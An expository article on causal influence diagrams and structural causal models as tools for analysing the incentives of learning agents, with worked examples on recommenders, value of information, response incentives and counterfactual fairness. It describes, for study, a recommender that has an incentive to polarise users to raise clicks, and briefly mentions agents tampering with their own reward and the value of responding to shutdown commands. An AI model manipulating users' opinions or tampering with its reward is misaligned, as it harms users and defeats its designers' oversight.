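# Causal influence diagrams and structural causal models for reasoning about incentives, safety and fairness in reinforcement learning

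## Causal models, influence diagrams and how they describe a learning agent

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and special nodes mark an agent's decisions and what it earns utility from. Since 2019, Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and collaborators at DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto have used these diagrams to study machine learning systems. They want to know which facts a system trained on a given objective in a given environment will use, and which parts of that environment it will try to change.

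A system can often achieve its objective in ways that nobody intended. A standard example is a recommender system scored on clicks. Its designers want it to find posts that suit each user's interests, but it could also raise its score by showing posts that change the user's opinions so that their clicks become more predictable.

To predict which of these will happen, we need to represent a choice, which influence diagrams do, and work out what would follow if things were different, which structural causal models do. The two methods were developed in separate fields.

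### Where the method came from

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date the invention to the mid-1970s and recall that a single diagram replaced clumsy work with decision trees, in which every sequence of choices and chance events has its own branch. *Influence Diagrams*, the paper that set out the idea, cites a 1976 report that they wrote with three colleagues at SRI International under a contract with DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the reprint of that paper, Howard and Matheson (2005) recommend the diagram as something that computers can process and people with no technical training can read.

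Influence diagrams had only a mild effect on research into automated reasoning. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, attributes this to the original version's lack of a formal account of how to represent probabilities in modules, construct a diagram systematically, encode independence, or compute efficiently. Researchers turned instead to Bayesian networks, which are graphs of chance variables with a conditional probability distribution attached to each. Judea Pearl did much to develop Bayesian networks, so he is not a neutral judge. He went on to build the theory of structural causal models, which he sets out in full in his book *Causality*.

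*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to several agents with different goals. In one example, a road is being extended past the plots of *n* landowners, and each owner decides what to build after seeing only the plots immediately to the north. The diagram grows in proportion to *n*, while a game tree grows exponentially.

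In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid described a "functional influence diagram", which put deterministic functions of Pearl's kind inside an influence diagram. Later work on AI eventually adopted this form, but Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) still attached ordinary conditional probabilities to their graphs in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a DeepMind preprint. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for observations that a decision-maker could safely ignore, to speed up the search for the best policy. Everitt and colleagues used the same sort of test to find which variables an agent would benefit from knowing or controlling. Companion preprints from the same year applied the diagrams to proposed designs for advanced AI and to agents that interfere with their own reward.

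The AAAI paper *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combined the 2019 preprint with one from 2020 and added structural functions, because two new incentive concepts required counterfactuals. According to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Carey worked, he and Everitt founded a working group on the subject in late 2020. The Causal Incentives Working Group now lists both preprints as superseded by the AAAI paper. Continuing work on the formalism includes *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, by Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, which covers agents who disagree about which game they are playing.

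### Structural causal models, with a worked recommender

A structural causal model (SCM) computes every variable from its direct causes and one random input. The version that Everitt and colleagues take from Pearl has four parts:

- a set of endogenous variables, which are the ones the model explains;
- a set of exogenous variables, one for each endogenous variable, which stand for whatever the modeller has left out;
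- a function for each endogenous variable, which gives its value from the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its own exogenous variable;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which makes them independent of one another.

The functions cannot form a loop, so once the random inputs have values, one can compute every other variable by working through the graph. The probability of any outcome is the total probability of the input settings that lead to it. The random inputs must also be independent of each other, so if a hidden trait of users influences both what they see and what they click, the modeller has to draw that trait as a variable in the graph.

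Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a small recommender in which a post D affects a user's opinion O, and D and O together affect the clicks U. Some invented numbers make it possible to calculate. Let D = 1 stand for a polarising post and D = 0 for a neutral one, and let O = 1 mean that the user has become polarised. The functions are

O = D × N

U = 5 − D + 4O

where N is a random input that equals 1 for 60% of users and 0 for the rest. A neutral post never polarises anyone. A polarising post polarises the 60% who are susceptible. In itself it costs one click, perhaps because it is less pleasant to read, but a polarised user clicks four times more than an unpolarised one would on the same post.

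An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. X then no longer depends on its usual causes, but it still affects the variables downstream of it. A *soft* intervention instead replaces the function for X with a different function of the same parents and random input. The value that another variable takes under do(X = x) is its *potential response*. Here, O(1) denotes the user's opinion under do(D = 1), and O(0) denotes the opinion under do(D = 0).

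Under do(D = 0) nobody becomes polarised and every user clicks 5 times. Under do(D = 1) the susceptible users click 5 − 1 + 4 = 8 times and the others 5 − 1 = 4 times, so the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 clicks, 1.4 more than without the polarising post.

That figure leaves open how the post gets its extra clicks. A *nested counterfactual* gets at this by giving one variable the value it would have had under a different decision. Write U(d, O(d′)) for the clicks on post d from a user whose opinion is the one that post d′ would have produced. To compute it for a particular user, run the model with D = d′ and note the opinion that results. Then run it again with the same random inputs, with D = d, and with the opinion held at the value noted. There are four combinations:

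| Post shown | Opinion as it would be after | Notation | Susceptible users (60%) | Other users (40%) | Average clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | a neutral post | U(0, O(0)) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Polarising | a polarising post | U(1, O(1)) | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Polarising | a neutral post | U(1, O(0)) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral | a polarising post | U(0, O(1)) | 9 | 5 | 7.4 |

The neutral post gets 5 clicks. Switching to the polarising post while holding the user's opinion as it was under the neutral post gives 4, a change of −1. Keeping the neutral post but changing the opinion to what the polarising post would have made it gives 7.4, a change of +2.4. These are *path-specific effects*. Pearl calls the effect along D → U the natural direct effect and the effect along D → O → U the natural indirect effect. The polarising post gets more clicks overall only because it changes the user's opinion.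 An optimal recommender here therefore has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on opinion, which they define with this kind of nested counterfactual.

The two effects add up to the total of 1.4 because the formula for clicks is a plain sum. With other formulas, they may not. Suppose polarised users also gave polarising posts one extra click, so that U = 5 − D + 4O + D × O. The polarising post would then average 7 clicks, a total effect of 2, while the effects along the two paths would still be −1 and +2.4. The remaining 0.6 arises only when D and O change together.

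### Adding the agent

An SCM must specify a function for every variable, including the post. But training will produce the function that selects posts, and the modeller wants to reason about that function before it exists. An influence diagram can leave it unspecified by representing the post as a decision.

A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph (its arrows never form a loop) made up of chance nodes, decision nodes and utility nodes. The agent's objective is the sum of the utility nodes, which have no outgoing arrows in the 2021 definition. An arrow into a decision node, called an *information link*, means that the agent observes the variable before it decides. The agent does not directly observe variables without such a link. All other arrows represent causal influence.

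The small recommender's diagram has one node of each type, three arrows (D → O, D → U and O → U) and no information links. Everitt and colleagues also draw a fuller version in which users have original opinions and the system can consult a model of those opinions when it picks posts.

A *structural causal influence model*, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), adds to the graph the random inputs, their distribution and a function for every node except the decisions. The agent chooses a decision from what it observes by following a policy π, which is a function from the decision's parents and its own random input to a decision. The random input allows the policy to be random. Adding π to a SCIM M gives every variable a function, which makes the model an ordinary SCM, written M_π by Everitt and colleagues. Interventions, potential responses and nested counterfactuals then apply without any new definitions.

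An optimal policy maximises expected total utility in that SCM. In the recommender, a policy that shows the polarising post with probability p earns 5(1 − p) + 6.4p = 5 + 1.4p clicks on average, which is largest at p = 1. Setting p = 1 gives an SCM in which D is always 1. We can still use this SCM for counterfactuals: if opinion had been what it is after a neutral post, there would have been 4 clicks (third row of the table).

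In the 2019 preprint, Everitt and colleagues treat it as fairly important to keep the graph separate from the model. Designers often know or can guess which variables influence which long before they know by how much, and a conclusion drawn from the graph alone holds for every model with that graph. But the graph contains less detail than the model. If polarisation added only one click instead of four, the polarising post would average 5 − 1 + 0.6 = 4.6 clicks and an optimal recommender would show neutral posts, although the diagram would be the same.

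### Agents that act over time

Reinforcement learning usually involves a sequence of decisions, and its standard mathematical description is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. It receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards (often with later ones discounted), and reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a high-value policy by trial and error.

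A CID for three steps of such a process has nine nodes: chance nodes S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the states, decision nodes D₁, D₂ and D₃ for the actions, and utility nodes R₁, R₂ and R₃ for the rewards.

- An information link runs from each state to the decision at the same step (S₁ → D₁, and so on).
- Each state and each decision has an arrow to the reward at the same step.
- S₁ and D₁ have arrows to S₂, and S₂ and D₂ have arrows to S₃.

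No arrow skips a step, which represents the condition that the next state depends only on the present one. This graph differs from the usual picture of an MDP, which has a circle for each possible state and arrows for the transitions. Here, S₂ is a single variable for the state at step two, and its possible values are all the states in the MDP.

To pick an optimal policy in this diagram the agent would have to know the transition probabilities, and a learning agent starts out without them. The 2019 preprint deals with this by adding one more chance node, Θ, whose value settles what the transition probabilities are. Θ has arrows to S₂ and S₃ but no information link to any decision, and the model assigns a prior probability to each of its possible values. Each decision then needs information links from everything the agent has seen so far, past rewards included, since all of it may be evidence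 about Θ. Learning becomes part of what an optimal policy does, with no change to the formalism. (Rewards that the agent observes have arrows leading out of them. The 2019 definition allows this for utility nodes and the 2021 one does not, but a modeller can get round it with a chance node for the observed reward and a utility node that copies it.)

The 2021 paper's tests for incentives cover diagrams with one decision, and this one has three. One remedy is to fix decision rules for D₂ and D₃ in advance, which turns those nodes into chance nodes and leaves D₁ as the only decision. This works because, as Koller and Milch point out, a decision rule has the same form as a conditional probability distribution, giving a probability for each option under every combination of the parents' values. Fixing rules for all three decisions would leave a Bayesian network. In a SCIM, fixing the rules for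 D₂ and D₃ adds two functions to the list. D₁ then affects R₃ through S₂ and S₃, and part of that influence passes through D₂, which responds to S₂ as any other variable responds to its causes.

In the MDP with known probabilities, the natural way to choose the rules for later decisions is to work backwards. Once the agent has seen S₃, nothing that happened before step three matters, so one can find the best rule for D₃ first, then the best rule for D₂ given that, and then turn to D₁. Other assumptions about the later rules are possible, and the conclusion about D₁ can depend on them. For example, an agent has reason to pick up a key now only if its later policy will use the key to open something.

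The alternative is to treat the whole policy as the decision. A single decision node then represents the choice of policy, with arrows to the three actions, which become chance nodes. Everitt and colleagues consider the single-decision setting adequate for this case, for supervised learning and for contextual bandits (problems in which the agent sees some context, acts once and gets a reward).

An influence diagram has a fixed set of arrows, so however one groups the decisions, it cannot show a situation where the outcome of one step determines which variables can affect each other at the next. A decision tree is more flexible, but much larger.

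### Why correlations are not enough

The recommender's logs of posts, opinions and clicks can be misleading about how a post affects clicks. Suppose half the users are heavy clickers, who add three clicks to any post, and an older version of the system showed polarising posts to all of them and neutral posts to everyone else. The logs would show an average of 9.4 clicks on polarising posts and 5 on neutral ones. Only 1.4 of the 4.4-click difference would be due to the type of post, and the other 3 would be due to heavy clickers receiving the polarising posts.

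Assigning posts at random would fix that problem and recover the 1.4, but not its split into −1 and +2.4. Clicking could instead come first, with a polarising post getting 8 clicks from 60% of users and 4 from the others, and the long clicking session then polarising the 60%. This rival account differs from the original only in the direction of the arrow between O and U, and it gives the same joint frequencies of posts, clicks and opinions for every policy the recommender might follow. But in the rival account opinion has no effect on clicks, so the whole 1.4 is a direct effect of the post, and a user becoming polarised brings the recommender no extra clicks.

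The arrows in an ordinary influence diagram need not be causal, so they do not establish the direction of causation. In the 1990s, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter proposed a partial standard: every variable that a decision affects must be a descendant of that decision. Both accounts of the recommender meet this standard, because opinions and clicks are descendants of the post in each.

Everitt and colleagues give a similar argument in an appendix. They present two diagrams that agree on all probabilities under every policy and that both satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's standard, but one of them omits a real arrow from a variable X to the utility. Only the diagram with the arrow correctly shows whether X is worth controlling. In another pair, the direction of an arrow between two variables determines whether an optimal decision responds to one of them. Everitt and colleagues therefore require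 *all* arrows outside the information links to be causal. Value of information is the exception, because whether an observation would help an agent depends only on probabilities.

Heckerman and Shachter questioned this demand, according to the 2019 preprint by Everitt and colleagues, because they doubted that an intervention always has a clear meaning. For example, it is unclear what intervening on a person's sex would mean. They preferred to write each possible intervention into the diagram as an explicit decision. Their doubt also applies to any analysis of discrimination that uses do() to set a person's sex or race.

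Dawid objected that an SCM's functions force a modeller to specify deterministic relationships about which the modeller may know nothing, and that the choice of functions can change the answer to a counterfactual question. In a variation on the recommender example, each post leaves half of the users who see it polarised. Which post a user sees might make no difference to anyone, or each post might polarise exactly the users whom the other would not, so that it makes a difference to everyone. Any experiment on the posts would give the same frequencies in both cases, but an SCM has to pick one. Dawid (2014) defends an approach without potential responses or deterministic functions, which he considers simpler both philosophically and mathematically.

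The averages behind the −1 and the +2.4 are fairly safe from Dawid's objection. Given independent random inputs, they depend only on how often each post polarises users and on the mean clicks for each combination of post and opinion, not on how any particular user would have responded. But one combination, a polarised user looking at a neutral post, never occurs in the model unless someone sets the opinion from outside. The 9 clicks in the table are therefore an assumption about the mechanism that could not be confirmed from logs of this recommender. The objection applies more to claims about individuals and to the response incentive, because the definition of that incentive compares decisions one setting of the random inputs at a time.

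Everitt and colleagues accept that their method needs the causal structure as an input, but argue that for AI systems much of it follows from design choices. That seems right for part of the diagram. The people who build a recommender know some of the arrows because they decide what it observes and how clicks enter its objective. But they would have to find out whether a post changes anyone's opinion and whether that change leads to more clicks.

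## What an optimal agent uses: value of information and response incentives

Suppose a robot must decide whether to cross a bridge that is safe with probability 0.8. Crossing has utility +1 if the bridge is safe and −9 if it is not, and waiting has utility 0. A sensor indicates whether the bridge is safe and is right 90% of the time. In the causal influence diagram, the bridge's condition B has arrows to the sensor's reading S and to the utility U. The robot's decision D also has an arrow to U, and an information link runs from S to D.

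Without the sensor, crossing earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the robot's best choice is to wait, which earns 0.

With the sensor, the robot gets a "safe" reading if the bridge is safe and the sensor is right (probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or if the bridge is unsafe and the sensor is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). Crossing after every "safe" reading earns an expected 0.72 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.54. Crossing after "unsafe" readings as well would change this by 0.08 × 1 − 0.18 × 9 = −1.54, so the robot should wait after those, and the best expected value is 0.54. A robot that could observe the bridge's condition directly would cross exactly when the bridge was safe and earn an expected 0.8.

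### Materiality and value of information

An observation X is *material* if deleting the information link X → D lowers V*(M), the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a SCIM M. The sensor's reading is material because deleting its link lowers V* from 0.54 to 0.

*Value of information* extends this to variables that the agent does not observe. A variable X has value of information if it is material once the link X → D is added to the model. Its value is the amount by which the link raises V*. For a robot that already has the sensor, seeing the bridge's condition is worth 0.8 − 0.54 = 0.26. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, because a link from one of them to D would create a cycle.

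The value of an observation depends on what else the agent can see. Suppose all the sensor's errors are due to fog. It is always right on the 80% of days that are clear and right half the time on foggy days, so it is still right 90% of the time overall. A robot that observes both the fog and the reading should wait when there is fog and trust the sensor otherwise, which earns 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Observing the fog is therefore worth 0.10 to a robot with the sensor, but nothing to a robot without it, because fog is unrelated to whether the bridge is safe.

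### Response incentives

A variable can have positive value of information even when it cannot affect what the agent does. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot would benefit from knowing the altitude, but a change in altitude will not change the pilot's decision. The paper proposes the response incentive to identify the variables that an optimal decision depends on.

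A policy *responds* to X if some intervention do(X = x) changes its decision for at least one setting ε of the model's random inputs. Formally, D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε), where D_x(ε) is the policy's decision with the intervention and D(ε) is its decision without it. There is a *response incentive* on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

The robot with the sensor has only one optimal policy, which is to cross if the reading is "safe" and otherwise wait. When the bridge is safe and the sensor is working correctly, the robot crosses. If we then intervene to make the bridge unsafe but keep the random inputs the same, the sensor still works correctly, so the reading changes to "unsafe" and the robot waits. There is therefore a response incentive on the bridge's condition, even though the robot never observes it.

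The definition requires *every* optimal policy to respond because an agent may be indifferent between some of its options. If the robot could cross on the left or the right for the same reward, it could choose a side by the colour of the paint on the railings and still be optimal. Always choosing the left would also be optimal, so there is no response incentive on the paint. An agent can therefore ignore a variable that has no response incentive and still be optimal, but it may respond to the variable anyway.

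Value of information and response incentives can occur separately. In the last row of this table, last year's repairs are assumed to affect the payoff only through the bridge's condition.

| What the robot observes | Variable in question | Value of information | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bridge's condition | 0.80 | No |
| Sensor | Bridge's condition | 0.26 | Yes |
| Sensor | Sensor's reading | 0.54 | Yes |
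| Sensor | Fog | 0.10 | Yes |
| Sensor and bridge's condition | Sensor's reading | 0 | No |
| Bridge's condition | Last year's repairs | 0 | Yes |

A designer would usually want a response incentive on a shutdown command, but not on an applicant's race. A response incentive on race means that every optimal policy violates counterfactual fairness.

### Testing the graph

Each concept has a test that needs only the diagram. A diagram *admits* value of information for X, or a response incentive on X, if at least one model with that diagram has it. The tests use *d-separation*, a rule for determining from a graph which variables can carry information about which others.

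A path here is any sequence of nodes joined by arrows, whichever way the arrows point. Let Z be the set of variables whose values are known. Z blocks a path between two variables outside Z if either of these holds:

- the path contains a chain A → W → C or a fork A ← W → C, and W is in Z;
- the path contains a *collider* A → W ← C, and neither W nor any descendant of W is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. Then, once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y in any model with that graph. If Z leaves any path unblocked, X and Y are d-connected given Z.

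The rule for colliders explains the fog example. The only path from fog to utility that does not go through the decision is fog → reading ← bridge → utility. The reading is a collider, so it blocks this path until the robot sees it. The path then opens because the robot can infer more about the bridge from the reading and the fog together than from the reading alone.

An observation X is *nonrequisite* if D and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of D. In symbols, with Pa^D for the observations and U^D for those utility nodes, the condition is

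X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X}.

Otherwise X is *requisite*. Utility nodes that the decision cannot affect do not count, since predicting them does not help the agent choose. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram.

Everitt and colleagues prove two criteria for diagrams with one decision:

- The diagram admits value of information for X, where X is not a descendant of D, if and only if X is requisite once the link X → D has been added.
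- The diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D.

In the bridge diagram, the path S ← B → U is open given D, so the reading S is requisite and the minimal reduction keeps every arrow. The reduction contains the path B → S → D, so the diagram admits a response incentive on the bridge's condition B. If the robot can also observe B, then B blocks the path from S to U. The reading becomes nonrequisite, and the minimal reduction drops the link S → D.

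### Why a negative answer can be trusted

A test is sound if it never rules out an incentive that some model with the diagram has. To show this for value of information, suppose that X is nonrequisite. For each decision and each combination of the other observations, the expected utility downstream of D is then the same for every value of X, so a decision that is best for one value of X is best for all of them. An agent can therefore follow any optimal policy while always acting as though X had one fixed, possible value. This new policy has the same expected utility as the original and doesn't use X.

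Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can drop all its nonrequisite observations at once without doing worse. Judging each observation by probabilities alone would not guarantee this. If two sensors always give identical readings, neither is any use to a robot that has the other, but a robot that discarded both would do worse. The graphical test counts both sensors as requisite because each has an open path to utility through the bridge's condition.

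There is therefore always an optimal policy that uses only the links in the minimal reduction. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to D, no intervention on X can change the decision under that policy. Since at least one optimal policy does not respond to X, there is no response incentive on X.

### Why a positive answer needs a separate proof

A test is complete if it rules out everything that can be ruled out from the graph alone. Proving this for value of information requires showing that, for every requisite observation, there is a model with that graph in which the agent does better with the observation than without it. If X and U are d-connected, they are known to be statistically dependent in some model with the graph, but dependence alone does not show that the agent does better with the observation.

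For example, if the robot's sensor were right only 65% of the time, the diagram would be the same, but the robot should wait whatever the reading. Crossing is worthwhile only if the bridge is more than 90% likely to be safe, and a "safe" reading from this sensor would raise the probability from 80% to about 88%. The reading would still be evidence about the reward from crossing, but it would have no value to the robot.

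Nielsen and Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it treated an observation as requisite whenever the probabilities of the utility depended on it, without showing that the attainable utility would change. Nielsen and Jensen's criterion also wrongly conditioned on all the observations, including the one being tested. Taken literally, it would miss useful observations, because conditioning on an observation blocks every path that starts from it.

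Everitt and colleagues instead construct a model in which the observation has to be valuable. To show that the diagram in which the robot observes both the fog F and the sensor's reading S admits value of information for the fog, we can let F and the bridge's condition B be independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1. We then set S = F × B and U = B × D, where D can be −1, 0 or +1, so the robot earns most by matching the sign of B. Neither S nor F helps alone, but F × S = F × F × B = B, so a robot that sees both can match B every time and earn 1. Without F, its expected utility is 0 under every policy.

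The same method works for longer paths with more colliders. Each collider is the product of the two coin flips on either side of it. The agent observes the colliders or copies of them and multiplies all the observations to get the sign it needs.

To create a response incentive on a variable X further upstream, Everitt and colleagues set X to 1 by default and multiply the useful observation by X. The intervention do(X = 0) then removes the observation's information. Any decision made after the intervention is independent of the sign the agent has to match, so it would score 0 on average, while an optimal decision without the intervention scores 1. Under any optimal policy, the decisions with and without the intervention must therefore differ for at least one setting of the random inputs.

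Models like this need not resemble any real system, so a positive result from either test shows only that an incentive is possible. If the diagram is right, a negative result rules the incentive out, so it is much more useful to a designer.

### When the agent makes several decisions

If an agent chooses the rules for several decisions together, an observation can appear useful for one decision only because it helps to predict another. Suppose the robot chooses a lane and then a speed, and its payoff depends on both. It sees the colour of the paint before each choice, and remembers the lane when it chooses the speed. The paint itself does not affect the payoff, but it counts as requisite for the choice of lane because an open path runs from paint to speed to payoff.

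Nilsson and Lauritzen's 2000 procedure deals with this by deleting nonrequisite links one at a time and retesting after each deletion. Given the lane and the speed, the paint is d-separated from the payoff, so the link from paint to speed can be deleted. That removes the only open path from the paint to the payoff, so the link from paint to lane can then be deleted too. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph.

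Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that this procedure never deletes a valuable link. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the converse for *soluble* diagrams, that if a link from a chance node to a decision survives the procedure, then some model gives that observation positive value. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each can be found without knowing the rules for the earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its past decisions and observations always has a soluble diagram, and some forgetful agents do too.

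The one-decision construction does not carry over directly. Suppose decision D comes before decision D′, both observe a coin flip X, and D can affect the utility only through D′. If the payoff is simply for D′ to match X, D′ can do so unaided, and D doesn't need to see X. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by adding a second task. There are two random bits, and D chooses which one D′ sees. D′ then names a position and states the bit at that position. It scores one point if the bit is right and another if the position matches X. D′ can be sure of both points only if D chooses the position that matches X. The agent can therefore always score 2 if D observes X, but otherwise it can average at most 1.75, because half the time D′ sees the wrong bit and does best by naming the position that matches X and guessing the bit. For longer sequences, van Merwijk and colleagues nest such tasks in a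 tree and solve the decisions from last to first.

The theorem covers chance nodes but not remembered decisions. In the paint example, the procedure keeps the link from lane to speed because the lane affects the payoff. But remembering the lane has no value, since the robot can decide on the best lane in advance and choose a speed to suit it.

### Agents with limited memory

If the robot forgets its lane before it chooses a speed, the diagram is no longer soluble. The procedure now keeps both links from the paint, because conditioning on either choice alone leaves a path open from the paint through the other choice. The links still have no value. The robot might use the paint's colour to coordinate its choices, but its average payoff over the colours cannot exceed its payoff for the best colour, and it could get that payoff without seeing the paint by always acting as if it had seen that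 colour.

*Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2020) turned arguments of this kind into a general test for groups of observations that an optimal policy can do without. The test also uses the fact that there is always a deterministic optimal policy, under which the inputs to a decision determine the decision. It is also sound for insoluble diagrams. The paper includes an independent proof of the completeness result for one decision.

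Lee and Bareinboim also ask which variables an agent should control, and show that controlling all of them can be a mistake. In their example, an agent sees C and can set X₁ and X₂. The reward is 1 if C = 1 or if X₂ matches a hidden coin flip, and 0 otherwise. If the agent doesn't set X₂, an existing mechanism gives it the coin's value when X₁ equals C and the opposite value when they differ. An agent that sets X₁ equal to C and leaves X₂ alone therefore always earns 1. An agent that sets both variables can't know the coin's value, so it averages at most 0.75. An agent that does nothing averages 0.9, because X₁ differs from C only 20% of the time when left alone. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of what to control as one of the field's basic tasks, and notes that most of the literature takes the set of actions as given.

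It is harder to determine whether Lee and Bareinboim's test for useless observations is complete. Suppose a drone can see the bridge and can raise a flag, the robot can see only the flag, and one policy controls both. If the drone raises the flag exactly when the bridge is safe, the robot can earn 0.8, compared with 0 if it cannot see the flag. A raised flag could just as well mean "unsafe", so the best rule for the robot depends on the drone's rule, and the diagram is insoluble. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) analyses this graph with a fair coin in place of the bridge. None of the earlier general results settled whether the second decision could benefit from observing the first, so the paper constructs a model in which it does.

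Carey, Lee and Evans then extended the result to a large class of graphs. Lee and Bareinboim's test begins with a lemma that has three conditions. In the simplest case, the first requires that, once we know the decision and the observations the agent would keep, learning the agent's rule tells us nothing more about the outcome. The flag violates this condition because, if we know that the robot crossed, learning its rule tells us about the flag, and so about the bridge. Carey, Lee and Evans prove that if this condition fails for every observation in a graph, and every decision and observation also passes the basic one-decision checks, then each observation is material in some model.

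The main difficulty in the proof is that an earlier decision may pass on, in a single message, everything the observation under test was supposed to provide. The proof therefore gives the hidden variable more bits than the earlier decision can transmit, so the later decision still needs the observation to know which bit the message contains.

As of July 2024, no one had proved whether the remaining conditions of Lee and Bareinboim's test are necessary, and Carey, Lee and Evans give examples of graphs where neither answer is easy to establish. The test can show that an observation is useless to an agent with limited memory, but when it doesn't, the observation could have value in some model or in none. Van Merwijk and colleagues left response incentives in settings with several decisions to future work.

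## When the most accurate predictor is unfair

A university that predicts applicants' grades wants accurate predictions, and it also wants to treat applicants the same regardless of race or gender. These aims can conflict, and Everitt and colleagues use this case to show how a causal influence diagram can reveal the conflict before anyone trains a model.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a prediction about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Checking this in a structural causal model takes three steps. We infer what the person's random inputs might be from what we know about them, set the sensitive attribute G to another value, and recompute everything that G affects, including the prediction. In the notation used for policies, π is counterfactually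 fair with respect to G if

Pr_π(D_g′ = d | pa, g) = Pr_π(D = d | pa, g)

for every decision d, every pair of values g and g′, and every combination of observations pa that can occur together with g. Here D_g′ is the decision under do(G = g′).

Changing someone's race in the model also changes whatever their race has caused, such as which school they went to. Leaving race out of the inputs therefore does not guarantee fairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge members of that race. If all the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because it measures how much more a driver likes red than is usual for their race, which indicates aggression.

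Kusner and colleagues also prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that G does not affect. These variables can include hidden ones if the model provides a way to infer them.

Everitt and colleagues proved that, in a model with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to G if and only if there is a response incentive on G. A response incentive on G means that every optimal policy's decision changes under some intervention on G.

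If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy makes the same decision under every intervention on G, whatever the random inputs, so it is fair. Conversely, suppose that some optimal policy is fair. It might still respond to G, because a policy that randomises can make different decisions in two situations while giving each decision the same probability in both. But because the policy is fair, intervening on G does not change the *set* of decisions it might make. Everitt and colleagues therefore put all possible decisions in a fixed order and define a new policy that always picks the first one in the set. Every decision in the set is optimal, so the new policy is optimal, and it does not respond to G.

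### The grade-prediction diagram

In the university's diagram, race affects which high school an applicant attended, the high school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. The predictor observes the applicant's high school and gender. Its utility is accuracy, which depends on the real and predicted grades. Everitt and colleagues assume that gender has no effect on grades or on the choice of school.

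Knowing gender does not improve the predictor's accuracy, because the only path from gender to accuracy runs through the prediction itself. The minimal reduction therefore removes the information link from gender to the prediction, so there is no response incentive on gender. A predictor could still be unfair to women, but that would not make it more accurate.

High school is a requisite observation, so the minimal reduction keeps the path race → high school → predicted grade, and the diagram admits a response incentive on race. But race has no value of information, because it doesn't improve a prediction that already uses the high school. A designer who checked only whether knowing applicants' race would improve the predictions would be reassured and miss the problem.

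Everitt and colleagues propose removing the predictor's access to the high school. The table shows what the diagram admits before and after.

| Variable | Value of information, school observed | Response incentive, school observed | Value of information, school removed | Response incentive, school removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

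Race now has value of information, so if someone later adds an input that correlates with race, an accurate predictor will use that input.

The loss of accuracy equals the high school's value of information in the new diagram. Suppose that half the applicants come from a school whose students average 70 at university and half from one whose students average 60. A predictor given the school predicts 70 or 60. Without the school, it has only gender as an input, so it should predict 65 for everyone. Under squared error, this raises its expected loss by 5² = 25, from 100 to 125 if grades within each school have a standard deviation of 10. Since every applicant gets the same prediction, the predictions also can't help choose between them.

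Kusner and colleagues tried a less drastic remedy on survey data covering 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores, both of which they believed race and sex had influenced. One of their methods predicts the earlier grades and exam scores from race and sex, then uses only the errors of those predictions as inputs. Its root-mean-square error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model with every input and 0.894 for one that merely left out race and sex. A second method, which infers a hidden "knowledge" variable, scored 0.929. If the causal models are right, these two methods are fair, with errors about 5% and 6% larger than those of the model with every input. But Kusner and colleagues think the first-year grades are biased too, in which case part of the extra error arises because the fair methods don't reproduce that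 bias.

### Gaps that the labels do not contain

In the grade example, race affects the real grades as well as the predictions. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, study what a predictor adds to the disparities already in its training labels. For a label Y and a prediction Ŷ, they define *introduced total variation* as

|E(Ŷ | g₁) − E(Ŷ | g₀)| − |E(Y | g₁) − E(Y | g₀)|,

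the gap between the groups' average predictions minus the gap between their average labels. It can be positive even when the labels have no gap at all.

In an example with two groups of equal size, A and B, half the members of each group are skilled. The label is 1 for skilled people and 0 for everyone else. Every skilled member of A passes a test, but only 60% of the skilled members of B do, and no unskilled person does. Under squared error, the best prediction is the probability, given the inputs, that the person is skilled.

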